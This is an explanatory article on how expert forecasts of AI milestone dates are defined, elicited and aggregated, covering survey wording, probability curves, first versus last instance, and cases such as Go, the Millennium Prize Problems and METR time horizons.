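# Expert forecasts of AI milestone dates: defining the target year, asking for it and combining the answers

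## What a forecast of a milestone date contains

In expert forecasts of AI milestone dates, people who know the field or have forecast well before estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated achievement. This achievement, or milestone, may be as narrow as folding laundry or as broad as doing all human work. The practice is older than current AI systems. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom mention an early poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, and a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College whose participants voted through a wireless device. Such forecasts now come from large surveys, standing panels, tournaments and public forecasting websites.

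A question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), answered by 1,714 AI researchers, shows what such a forecast contains. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also had to judge when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of them estimated the number of years until the probability of HLMI existing reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

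Suppose a respondent in the first half wrote 5, 20 and 60. Counted from 2023, those answers mean a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2083. Each of these forecasts has four parts: a milestone (machines do every task), a standard of performance (better and more cheaply than human workers), a probability and a year. Without the probability, "by 2043" could mean a near certainty or an even bet. A machine that did the work badly or very expensively would count if the forecast left out the standard.

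The assumption about science is also part of the answer, and quoting only the year leaves it out. If our respondent also sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule out HLMI by 2043, the overall probability of HLMI by then is 0.9 × 50%, or 45%.

### Reading a date off a curve

Nobody knows the year, so a single year is a poor record of what a forecaster believes. The fuller record is a probability distribution over years, usually in the form of a cumulative distribution function (CDF): the curve that gives, for each year, the probability that AI has reached the milestone by then. If T is the year of arrival, the curve is

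F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

The probability that a milestone has been reached by a given year can rise or stay level over time but never fall, because anything that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. Some respondents break this rule. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, excluded 555 answers from 206 participants in the 2023 survey because the probabilities were lower for later years.

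Here is an invented forecast, made in 2026, for some milestone:

| By the end of | Probability that AI has reached the milestone |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2031 | 25% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2042 | 75% |
| 2060 | 90% |
| 2100 | 92% |
| Ever | 92% |

The p-quantile is the year in which the curve first reaches probability p, or the smallest t for which F(t) ≥ p. The median is the 50% quantile, here 2035. The 10% quantile is 2028 and the 90% quantile is 2060. Subtracting one value of F from another gives the probability of the span between those years, so this forecaster puts 75% − 25% = 50% on the years from 2032 to 2042.

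Newspapers print the median, which can be misread as the year when the milestone will happen. The median in the table is 2035, but the four years from 2032 to 2035 together have a 25% chance, or about 6% a year. The curve is also lopsided, since the 10% point is seven years before the median and the 90% point is twenty-five years after it. This is common when a forecaster thinks that a milestone may be close but can imagine many ways for it to be delayed. The median alone shows none of this, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the curve instead. Its summary of expert opinion is that automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 and probably (80%) will be by 2103.

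Charts of survey results often show a second kind of spread, a shaded band around the curve. The curve is an aggregate forecast, one CDF made from many people's answers, and its slope reflects how unsure the respondents are and how much they differ from one another. The band reflects only how precisely the sample estimates the average view, so it narrows as more people answer. Grace and colleagues warn that the thinner band in 2023 came from a larger sample and does not show that predictions were converging.

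### The chance of "never"

The table stops at 92%. The missing 8% is the probability that AI never reaches the milestone, and in general

P(never) = 1 − (the level at which F flattens out).

If that level were 85%, the forecast would have no 90% point, and a respondent who had to name a year for 90% could truthfully answer only "never". Some respondents do give this answer. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recorded "never", "infinity" and similar replies as 100,000,000 years. In 2022 they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave. They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can represent "never" only as an extremely late date.

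One reason to report quantiles instead of averages is that a forecast can include a chance of "never". If that chance is 8%, the mean year of arrival is infinite. Replacing "never" with 100,000,000 years gives a mean wait of more than eight million years, while the median stays at 2035.

Another way to handle "never" is to ask about it separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a two-part question. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means roughly a commercial system that outdoes strong professionals across non-physical occupations. Panellists then gave the year in which they expected that agreement, assuming it happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050.

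The year 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it does not mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. If one person held both medians, their probability of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Their unconditional median would be later than 2050, in the year when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. The 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100 includes later arrival as well as no arrival at all.

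### Three years that one question can mean

Many milestones are collections of tasks rather than single events like those discussed so far, so "the year AI can do it" has more than one meaning. An example is translating documents well enough that a reader of both languages finds the result as good as a professional translator's work.

The *breakthrough year* is the first year in which some AI system does the task, or one instance of it, to that standard. One lease properly translated from Polish into English is enough. The *exhaustion year* is the first year in which AI can do every instance to that standard, including smudged handwriting, a patent in a language with few written records and a poem that depends on a pun. The *partial-completion year* falls between them and is the first year in which AI can do a stated share of the instances, say 90% of all the documents that people want translated.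 That share needs a unit. Routine letters are numerous and cheap to translate, so 90% of documents, 90% of pages and 90% of translators' fees are three different targets.

If the standard is held fixed, the breakthrough year is the first year in which AI masters any single instance, and the exhaustion year is the year in which it masters the last one. The partial-completion year cannot come before the breakthrough year or after the exhaustion year, so the three CDFs cannot cross. A forecaster might coherently give a 99% probability that the breakthrough happens by 2035, 80% that AI reaches the 90% mark by then, and 15% that it reaches exhaustion. Two experts who agree on every fact about translation could still name dates decades apart if one is thinking of the first lease that AI masters and the other of the last poem. "Never" is also a far more serious possibility for exhaustion, because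 a single document that AI never masters is enough to prevent it.

"Breakthrough year" and "exhaustion year" are not standard survey terms, but the surveys' wording reflects the distinction. One task in the survey by Grace and colleagues is to beat novices in 50% of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, which is a partial-completion target. Another covers all Atari games and uses a professional game tester as the standard. HLMI covers "every task", so it is an exhaustion target for all human work. Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when "the first general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a single system settles that question.

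Some forecasts resemble a partial-completion year but predict a success rate instead of the share of tasks completed. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. They project that, if recent trends persist, leading models will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" with 88% to 97% success by 2030. A model could reach a 90% success rate by always succeeding on nine tasks in ten or by succeeding nine times in ten on every task, and only the first would count as completing 90% of the tasks.

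Short labels don't specify exactly what counts as reaching a milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the aggregate forecast gave "human-level translation" a 50% chance of arriving by the middle of 2025. That date has passed, but the label alone doesn't show whether the milestone arrived on time, because that depends on how many kinds of text and how many languages the full wording covers.

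### The main exercises

The HLMI question comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, sends the survey to researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The median date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

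ESPAI surveys a new sample each time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives a standing panel new surveys over three years, according to FRI's *Introducing LEAP*. LEAP compares AI experts with the general public and with superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The two-part AGI question comes from LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026.

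FRI also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, and tried to persuade one another. For some questions, they gave the probability that something would happen before a fixed, distant year, for example that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100.

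Anyone who registers on Metaculus can make forecasts and revise them while a question is open. Each question has resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for judging whether the milestone has been reached.

### From the wording to the score, and who wants the date

These exercises follow the same order of work but differ in almost everything else. The organisers choose a milestone and decide whether the target year is that of the first success, a stated share or the last holdout. They write the standard and, if they intend to score anyone, the resolution criteria. They either fix the probability and ask for the year (the fixed-probabilities framing) or fix the year and ask for the probability (the fixed-years framing). They recruit respondents, turn each person's few points into a curve and combine the curves. Years later, somebody has to rule on whether the milestone arrived before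 anyone can score the forecasts. A choice at any of these steps can change the published date even if no respondent has changed their mind about AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, advises mainly US agencies, Congress and the national security community on how to use forecasts. It recommends that planners use a forecast to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence staffs prepare for a war they think unlikely. It also proposes triggers, observable events that should force a review of plans, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own. The report treats other decisions as much less dependent on the date, since investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline and workforce policy can respond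 to job losses as they appear.

For contingency planning, the early end of the curve matters more than the median. The 2023 ESPAI put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so an agency that prepares for risks with a 10% chance would have to plan for 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which the median AI forecasting expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that AI progress would soon compress six years of advances into two. The report notes that if such a speed-up led to further speed-ups, decades of progress could arrive within years, creating "extreme planning challenges" for institutions.

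Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They suspect this is partly why officials have made so little use of forecasts. They propose asking conditional questions, such as how the expected date would shift under a different investment or diplomatic strategy.

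## Defining the year a capability is first achieved

The breakthrough year is the year of the first success, so dating it requires a definition of success. A company's private model may do a task a year before customers can buy one that does. The private model may succeed only once in fifty attempts, with an engineer's help, and at a hundred times the price of a human worker. A milestone has several possible dates unless its definition specifies public availability, reliability, human help and cost.

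Adding a condition can delay the date or leave it where it was, but it can't bring the date forward. Any event that satisfies a strict wording also satisfies a looser one with fewer conditions, so in every year

F_strict(t) ≤ F_loose(t).

The size of the gap depends on the condition. For a milestone about the board game Go, a single clause made a difference of nearly eighteen years.

### The choices that fix the date

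Organisers can count any AI system towards a milestone or only those available to the public. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and never release some, so counting internal systems gives the earlier date. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question counts only a commercially available system. Organisers can also exclude machines designed for one job. The 2016 ESPAI, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), has a milestone for assembling any LEGO set with "non-specialized robotics hardware". Without those words, a purpose-built LEGO machine would count, and engineers could probably build one sooner than a general robot.

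The human standard also varies. In the 2016 survey, a translation system had to match an amateur fluent in both languages, while a running robot had to beat the fastest humans over five kilometres. For a fixed task, a higher standard means a later date. Grace and colleagues note that an earlier survey defined HLMI as doing most professions as well as a typical human. Their definition is more demanding, so they would expect the earlier survey to produce earlier dates.

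Across different tasks, the standard is a poor guide to the date:

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Median, in years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 5.6 |
| Beat the best human players at StarCraft 2 | 6.0 |
| Outplay professional testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 8.8 |
| Play a random computer game about as well as a novice, after less than 10 minutes of play | 12.4 |

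Beating the novice has the latest forecast date in the table, even though the novice is the weakest opponent, because the system gets so little practice. Only 24 to 44 people answered each question, so differences of about a year mean little.

The number of successes required matters as much as their quality. If a system has probability p of proving a certain theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt and 500 attempts, that is 99.3%. The system would almost certainly reach a milestone that needs one proof, but would fall far short of one that needs a proof in 80% of attempts. Repetition only helps if someone can identify a successful attempt, so the dates of these two milestones lie furthest apart in fields such as mathematics, where software can check the answers. One milestone in the 2016 survey, with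 a median of 43 years, required AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well, so a single famous proof would not satisfy it.

Every AI system relies on people to choose the problem and write the instructions. People may also comment on drafts, supply a method or select the best of several answers. The definition of HLMI requires "unaided machines" but leaves open which of these count as aid. A milestone that permits more of this help will be reached earlier, because people can make up for what the system does badly.

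The effect of a cost limit is easier to calculate. Let c be the system's cost as a multiple of the human cost, k the multiple that the milestone allows, and h the time in which the system's cost halves. The wait is then

h × log₂(c/k).

If a system cost 20 times as much as a person and its cost halved every year, it would meet the limit in the AGI question, five times the cost of equivalent human labour, in two years. It would take a little over four years in total to match the human cost, which it must beat to count as HLMI.

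A capability may also become feasible, be demonstrated and be deployed in different years. For full automation of labor, the ESPAI requires only that machines "could be built" to do each occupation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a LEAP question that counts a capability once some system has it, even if regulation or social norms prevent its use. Deployment can come much later. Waymo was delivering more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in the United States by April 2025, from which Murphy and colleagues estimated that driverless cars made about 0.27% of the country's ride-hailing trips. Their median expert expected 20% by 2030. Trials and regulators delay medicines. Murphy and colleagues gave panellists an analysis that put the average time from the first clinical trial to approval at 10.5 years, so AI could discover a successful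 drug a decade before anyone may sell it.

### Go with a limit on practice

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The ESPAI ran from 3 May to 28 June that year, and its Go milestone was to defeat the best players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". According to a note in the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee about 50,000 in his life. To reach the milestone, a system would therefore have to learn from about one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo did. The aggregate forecast of the 42 respondents gave this a 50% chance within 17.6 years, or by about the start of 2034.

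This survey's respondents answered after AlphaGo's victory, and the question itself mentioned the program, so the survey can't support the familiar press claim that experts missed AlphaGo by a decade. They were forecasting a program that would need far less training than AlphaGo. The mistake is easy to make because the chart of results labels the milestone "Go (same training as human)", and without the words in brackets, it seems to show that experts expected a Go champion to lose in the 2030s. Some specialists may well have made poor predictions about Go before 2016, but the evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere.

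The example also shows how much one condition can change the date. The milestone had already been reached without the limit on games, but respondents expected it to take nearly eighteen more years with the limit.

The Go milestone does not specify whether the system may train on other games, although a neighbouring milestone, on learning an unfamiliar computer game, explicitly allows this. A system might play 50,000 games of Go after learning from chess, Go textbooks and millions of written commentaries, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether it had trained only as much as a human.

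### LEAP's Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, chose seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when LEAP surveyed its panel in August and September 2025. LEAP asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the other six by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert answered 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 30% to 81%.

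The panellists disagreed partly about AI and mathematics, and partly because they had read the question differently. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Others doubted that current systems could produce the new concepts they thought a solution would need.

Clay's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and a prize, and for the Poincaré conjecture the gap was more than seven. Many panellists with low forecasts argued that this made the first two dates almost impossible, however good AI became. If a forecast for a prize starts from a forecast for publication, the waiting period gives

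F_prize(t) ≤ F_published(t − 2).

On this reading, the question about 2030 is really about solutions that appear by the end of 2028.

The resolution criteria, which Murphy and colleagues print in full, require credible reports by Clay that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial AI assistance. They do not mention winning a prize, and Clay could report a solution before the two years are up. A panellist who was confident of a solution in 2029 could therefore answer close to 100% for 2030 under the criteria and close to zero under the prize reading.

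The panel also disagreed about what "substantially assist" means. LEAP's analysis of the written explanations found that people with high forecasts tended to count anything that meaningfully sped up joint human and AI research, while those with low forecasts tended to set a higher bar. The criteria are closer to the higher bar, since they require a majority of five specialist mathematicians to agree that the AI's part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

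To apply the last part of that test, mathematicians have to judge a history that didn't happen. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium Problem, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, told the magazine that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, people could have produced the proof without AI, but they hadn't, so a panel of five could vote either way.

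Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a different version of the question. It requires an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030, higher than the 20% that LEAP's median expert gave for success by the end of 2030. The two forecasts were made months apart, and the Metaculus group is very small. Metaculus' wording is also stricter than LEAP's in excluding joint work, but looser in not requiring Clay's confirmation.

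### Claim, check and recognition

A test case came a year after LEAP's survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Whether this could happen had been an open question for roughly 90 years. OpenAI published the proof as a paper and in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. Quanta Magazine published *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) the same day, so a milestone judged by headlines would have resolved immediately.

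Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to confirm that this statement is the real problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a report on 6 October by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks that the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore probably doesn't invalidate the result, but a reader who follows the paper is not following the argument that Lean checked.

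Recognition will take longer. Clay's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal, followed by two years of scrutiny, according to Port in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, an Estonian radio commentary from December 2026. OpenAI has said that it will not seek the prize, and Clay has yet to decide how its rules apply to AI. When discussing a later proof of another Millennium Problem, Clay's president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

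| Event that the milestone counts | Date for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result |
|---|---|
| Developer announces a proof | 8 September 2026 |
| Outside experts accept the proof | No single date; Hansen's team reported the mismatch on 6 October 2026, and he considers the Lean version a solution |
| Clay awards a prize | September 2028 at the very earliest, even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the claim |

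Under LEAP's criteria, the question resolves to "No" for 2027 unless Clay reports by then that a solution has been found, even if every specialist has accepted the proof.

The other choices matter here too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours and described the internal model as unreleased. A milestone for public systems would not have counted the result in September. The human part was small, if Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) is right that several mathematicians coordinated the work without contributing as subject experts.

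Daily Baltic also gives an estimated cost of at least $10 million. LEAP's Millennium question has no cost limit, but its question on general AI progress requires the computing to cost no more than a suitable professional's salary for the same amount of time. At $100 an hour, 88 hours of a mathematician's time costs $8,800, so the run cost more than 1,100 times the limit. If the cost halved every year, it would take about ten years to come under the limit. If the limit were instead based on the time people would really need, ten mathematicians working for ten years at $150,000 a year each would cost $15 million, and a $10 million run would come under it.

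A milestone that just said "solve Navier–Stokes" would also leave its judges to decide whether OpenAI's September result was enough. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes the problem OpenAI solved as the "forced" Clay problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming a breakdown with no such force. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it.

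Alpöge's other claim that day, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, is a better test of "substantially assist" because he chose the approach and Anthropic's model Claude supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't fully understand. The date of the outside check is unclear. International Business Times Australia reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. Hindustan Times wrote four days later that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement was the right one.

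### Success half the time or four times in five

One correct proof is enough in mathematics, but in most work a model has to succeed repeatedly. The research organisation METR measures this reliability with its time horizon. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. An 80% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds at an estimated 80% of tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours.

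A simple version of the curve is

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H₅₀)ᵇ),

where L is the length of the task, H₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Solving for 80% gives

H₈₀ = H₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/b).

If b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would then succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of two hours, and its horizons would have to double twice before it reached 80% at eight hours. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) puts growth at roughly two doublings a year. With that rate and b = 1, the success rate in the milestone moves the date as follows:

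| Success rate required on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed | Wait after reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | none |
| 80% | 32 hours | 1 year |
| 95% | 152 hours | 2.1 years |
| 99% | 792 hours | 3.3 years |

Faster growth would shorten every wait in proportion, and a flatter curve would lengthen them.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when a model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours from there takes 2.4 doublings, which would happen by mid-2027 at two doublings a year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same calculation from that figure gives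 early 2027. The median expert had expected the longest horizon to reach only 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

All three medians are later than this extrapolation. Respondents may have expected progress to slow, or discounted METR's disputed scores on long tasks. They may also have read the question more strictly. A horizon of eight hours means 80% success on eight-hour tasks and a lower rate on longer ones, but "eight hours or more" could be read as requiring 80% success across all the longer tasks too.

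### Good enough to use

An Epoch AI researcher set a different standard for AI doing parts of his own job. He counted a task as complete only if the product was good enough that he would want to use it in practice. In early 2026 he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, trying to get AI agents to do them, and then forecast when AI would succeed on its first try:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
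|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for a complex economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of staff comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Work that failed the researcher's test might have passed a simpler one. Claude Code built a functioning website, but it lacked features and many of its predictions were far from those of the real model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a readable article, and the researcher gave it about forty comments. The revised draft still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. A milestone that asked only for "a working website" or "a readable article" would already have been reached.

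Task length was a poor guide to these dates. He expected AI to rebuild the website before it could move an article, even though rebuilding the website would take a person several days and moving an article takes him about two hours. Epoch AI cites a finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. A five-hour horizon on METR's main tasks could therefore correspond to as little as three minutes on visual computer-use tasks.

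He argues that benchmarks are skewed towards tidy tasks with clear answers because they need quick, automatic scoring. His example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic work tasks. Models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. The muted effects are limited evidence against the benchmark, because companies can be slow to adopt even a system that does the work well. His own tasks are more convincing evidence, because he was ready to use the results and still couldn't.

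The weakness of his standard is that only he can apply it. A less demanding editor might have published Claude's article, and his own taste may change by 2029. Other people can repeat METR's test, but it doesn't show whether anyone would want the product. Whoever defines a milestone can combine the two by asking several professionals whether they would use the work, without telling them whether a person or a machine did it.

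### A wording that settles the choices

The following milestone does this for one narrow task, translating commercial leases from Polish into English. An AI system reaches the milestone on the day it first passes this test:

1. Anyone can buy access to the system on that day, and its developer sells it for general use, not specifically for translation.
2. Law firms supply 100 leases, chosen at random from those their clients signed in the previous six months. The system has not trained on these leases but may have trained on anything else.
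3. Professional legal translators, each with at least five years' experience, translate the same leases.
4. Three other translators with the same experience judge every version without knowing who or what produced it. A version succeeds if at least two of them would send it to a client without changes.
5. The system has one attempt at each lease and passes if it succeeds on at least as many as the human translators do.
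6. The system receives the lease and one page of standard instructions, and may search the internet. Nobody comments on its drafts, edits them or chooses between them.
7. The developer's normal charge for the 100 translations is no more than the human translators' total fee.
8. The organisers test the five most widely used systems every January and July. The date of the milestone is the day of the test, even if the judges finish later, and no client needs to have used the system.

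Because the tests are six months apart, the recorded date can be about half a year late. A forecaster who expects internal models to be a year ahead of public ones can still answer the question by giving a date a year after the first internal success. Settling every choice also takes a lot of work. The first round needs 100 human translations and, with five systems to test, 1,800 judgements.

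## Defining the year a task is fully solved

A system could pass the lease test and still fail on the most unusual lease in Poland, because the test requires only a good result on a sample of 100. The exhaustion year comes only when there are no leases left that the system fails on, so it depends on the hardest instance in the whole class.

### The first instance and the last

Suppose that a task has n instances and that AI first solves instance i, to the required standard, in year Tᵢ. The breakthrough year is the smallest of these dates and the exhaustion year is the largest:

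breakthrough year = min(T₁, …, Tₙ)

exhaustion year = max(T₁, …, Tₙ).

A partial-completion year is a quantile of the same list of dates. For 50 instances, the 90% year is the 45th date, counting from the earliest.

A forecaster doesn't know the dates but can give a CDF for each. In the simplest case every instance has the same CDF, F, and the dates are independent, so knowing when AI solved one instance is no help in predicting the others. The probability that AI has solved all n by year t is then F(t) multiplied by itself n times:

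P(exhaustion by t) = F(t)ⁿ.

The breakthrough works like repeated attempts at one theorem, with instances in place of attempts. All n remain unsolved at t with probability (1 − F(t))ⁿ, and in every other case there has been a breakthrough, so

P(breakthrough by t) = 1 − (1 − F(t))ⁿ.

As an invented illustration, let F be a logistic curve, a symmetrical S-shape, with its centre at 10 years and a scale of 2 years:

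F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 10)/2)).

AI then has a 50% chance of solving any given instance within ten years. With 50 instances, the median exhaustion year is when F(t)⁵⁰ = 0.5, or F(t) = 0.986, which the curve reaches after 18.5 years. The median breakthrough year requires F(t) = 0.014, which the curve reaches after 1.5 years.

| Median wait in the illustration | 10 instances | 50 instances |
|---|---|---|
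| AI solves the first instance | 4.7 years | 1.5 years |
| AI has solved half | 9.6 years | 9.9 years |
| AI has solved 90% | 13.3 years | 14.1 years |
| AI has solved all | 15.3 years | 18.5 years |

The instances are equally hard in both columns, but a longer list has more chances of both an early success and a late one. Each further doubling of the list adds about 1.4 years to the median exhaustion year, while the 90% year hardly moves. This is a practical reason to ask experts about a share of the instances, because organisers can divide the same work into ten broad instances or fifty narrow ones, and that choice alone moves the exhaustion year by more than three years.

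### Stragglers, shared progress and endless lists

Independence is a poor assumption for AI, because one advance in training can bring many instances within reach at once. A better model splits each date into a part C that all instances share, such as the general pace of AI progress, and a part Eᵢ that belongs to the instance:

Tᵢ = C + Eᵢ.

If slower progress delays every date by two years, the gap between the first and the last stays the same, so only the individual parts create the gap. Suppose the shared part accounts for three quarters of the variance in the illustration. The individual parts then have half their former spread, and the gap for 50 instances shrinks from about 17 years to about 8.5. If the dates were perfectly correlated, AI would solve every instance in the same year, though that year could still be uncertain.

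Real instances also differ in difficulty. If they are independent and instance i has CDF Fᵢ, the probability of exhaustion by t is F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₙ(t). With or without independence, the probability of exhaustion can't exceed the probability for the hardest instance. A forecaster who gives one peculiar lease a 30% chance by 2035 can't give exhaustion more than 30% by then, however easy the other leases are. Looking for the hardest instance is therefore a better use of an expert's time than thinking about a typical one.

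Even a small chance that AI never solves a given instance can make it unlikely that AI ever solves them all. If each of n instances independently has a 1% chance of never being solved, the chance that AI eventually solves all of them is 0.99ⁿ. That is 61% for 50 instances and less than 1% for 500. With 69 or more instances, the chance is below 50%, so the forecast has no median year for solving all of them.

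Some classes of task are endless. People sign new leases every day, and mathematicians keep posing new conjectures. If instances are independent, the probability that all n are solved by year t is F(t)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows whenever F(t) is below 1. An endless list of independent instances therefore has no exhaustion year. Correlated instances can have one only if something limits how late the last of them are solved. Unsolved mathematics is an extreme case, since a problem leaves the class as soon as anyone solves it, and the class never runs out unless people stop posing new problems.

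One remedy is to freeze the list, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) did in *FrontierMath Erdős* with problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with a budget of $300 per problem, solved two of the 68 (3%). A frozen list can have an exhaustion year, though a conjecture that nobody can prove or disprove would prevent it. The year also depends on the budget allowed, since OpenAI's run on Navier–Stokes cost vastly more than $300.

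The other remedy is to replace "all" with a success rate. "The first year in which AI correctly translates 99% of the leases signed that year" can arrive even though people keep signing new leases.

### Ninety per cent of human tasks, then ninety-nine

An older survey shows how far apart experts' forecast dates are for AI completing nearly all human tasks and almost exactly all of them. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked about "human tasks", which they defined as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, so jobs invented later don't count. To complete a task, AI had to match a typical human.

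Respondents gave the number of years until it would be feasible for AI to do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks. For the two larger shares they answered twice, once for many specialised systems working between them and once for a single broadly capable system. The medians, in years from 2018, were:

| Share of tasks | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, by systems between them | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
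| 90%, by systems between them | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90%, by one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99%, by systems between them | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99%, by one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

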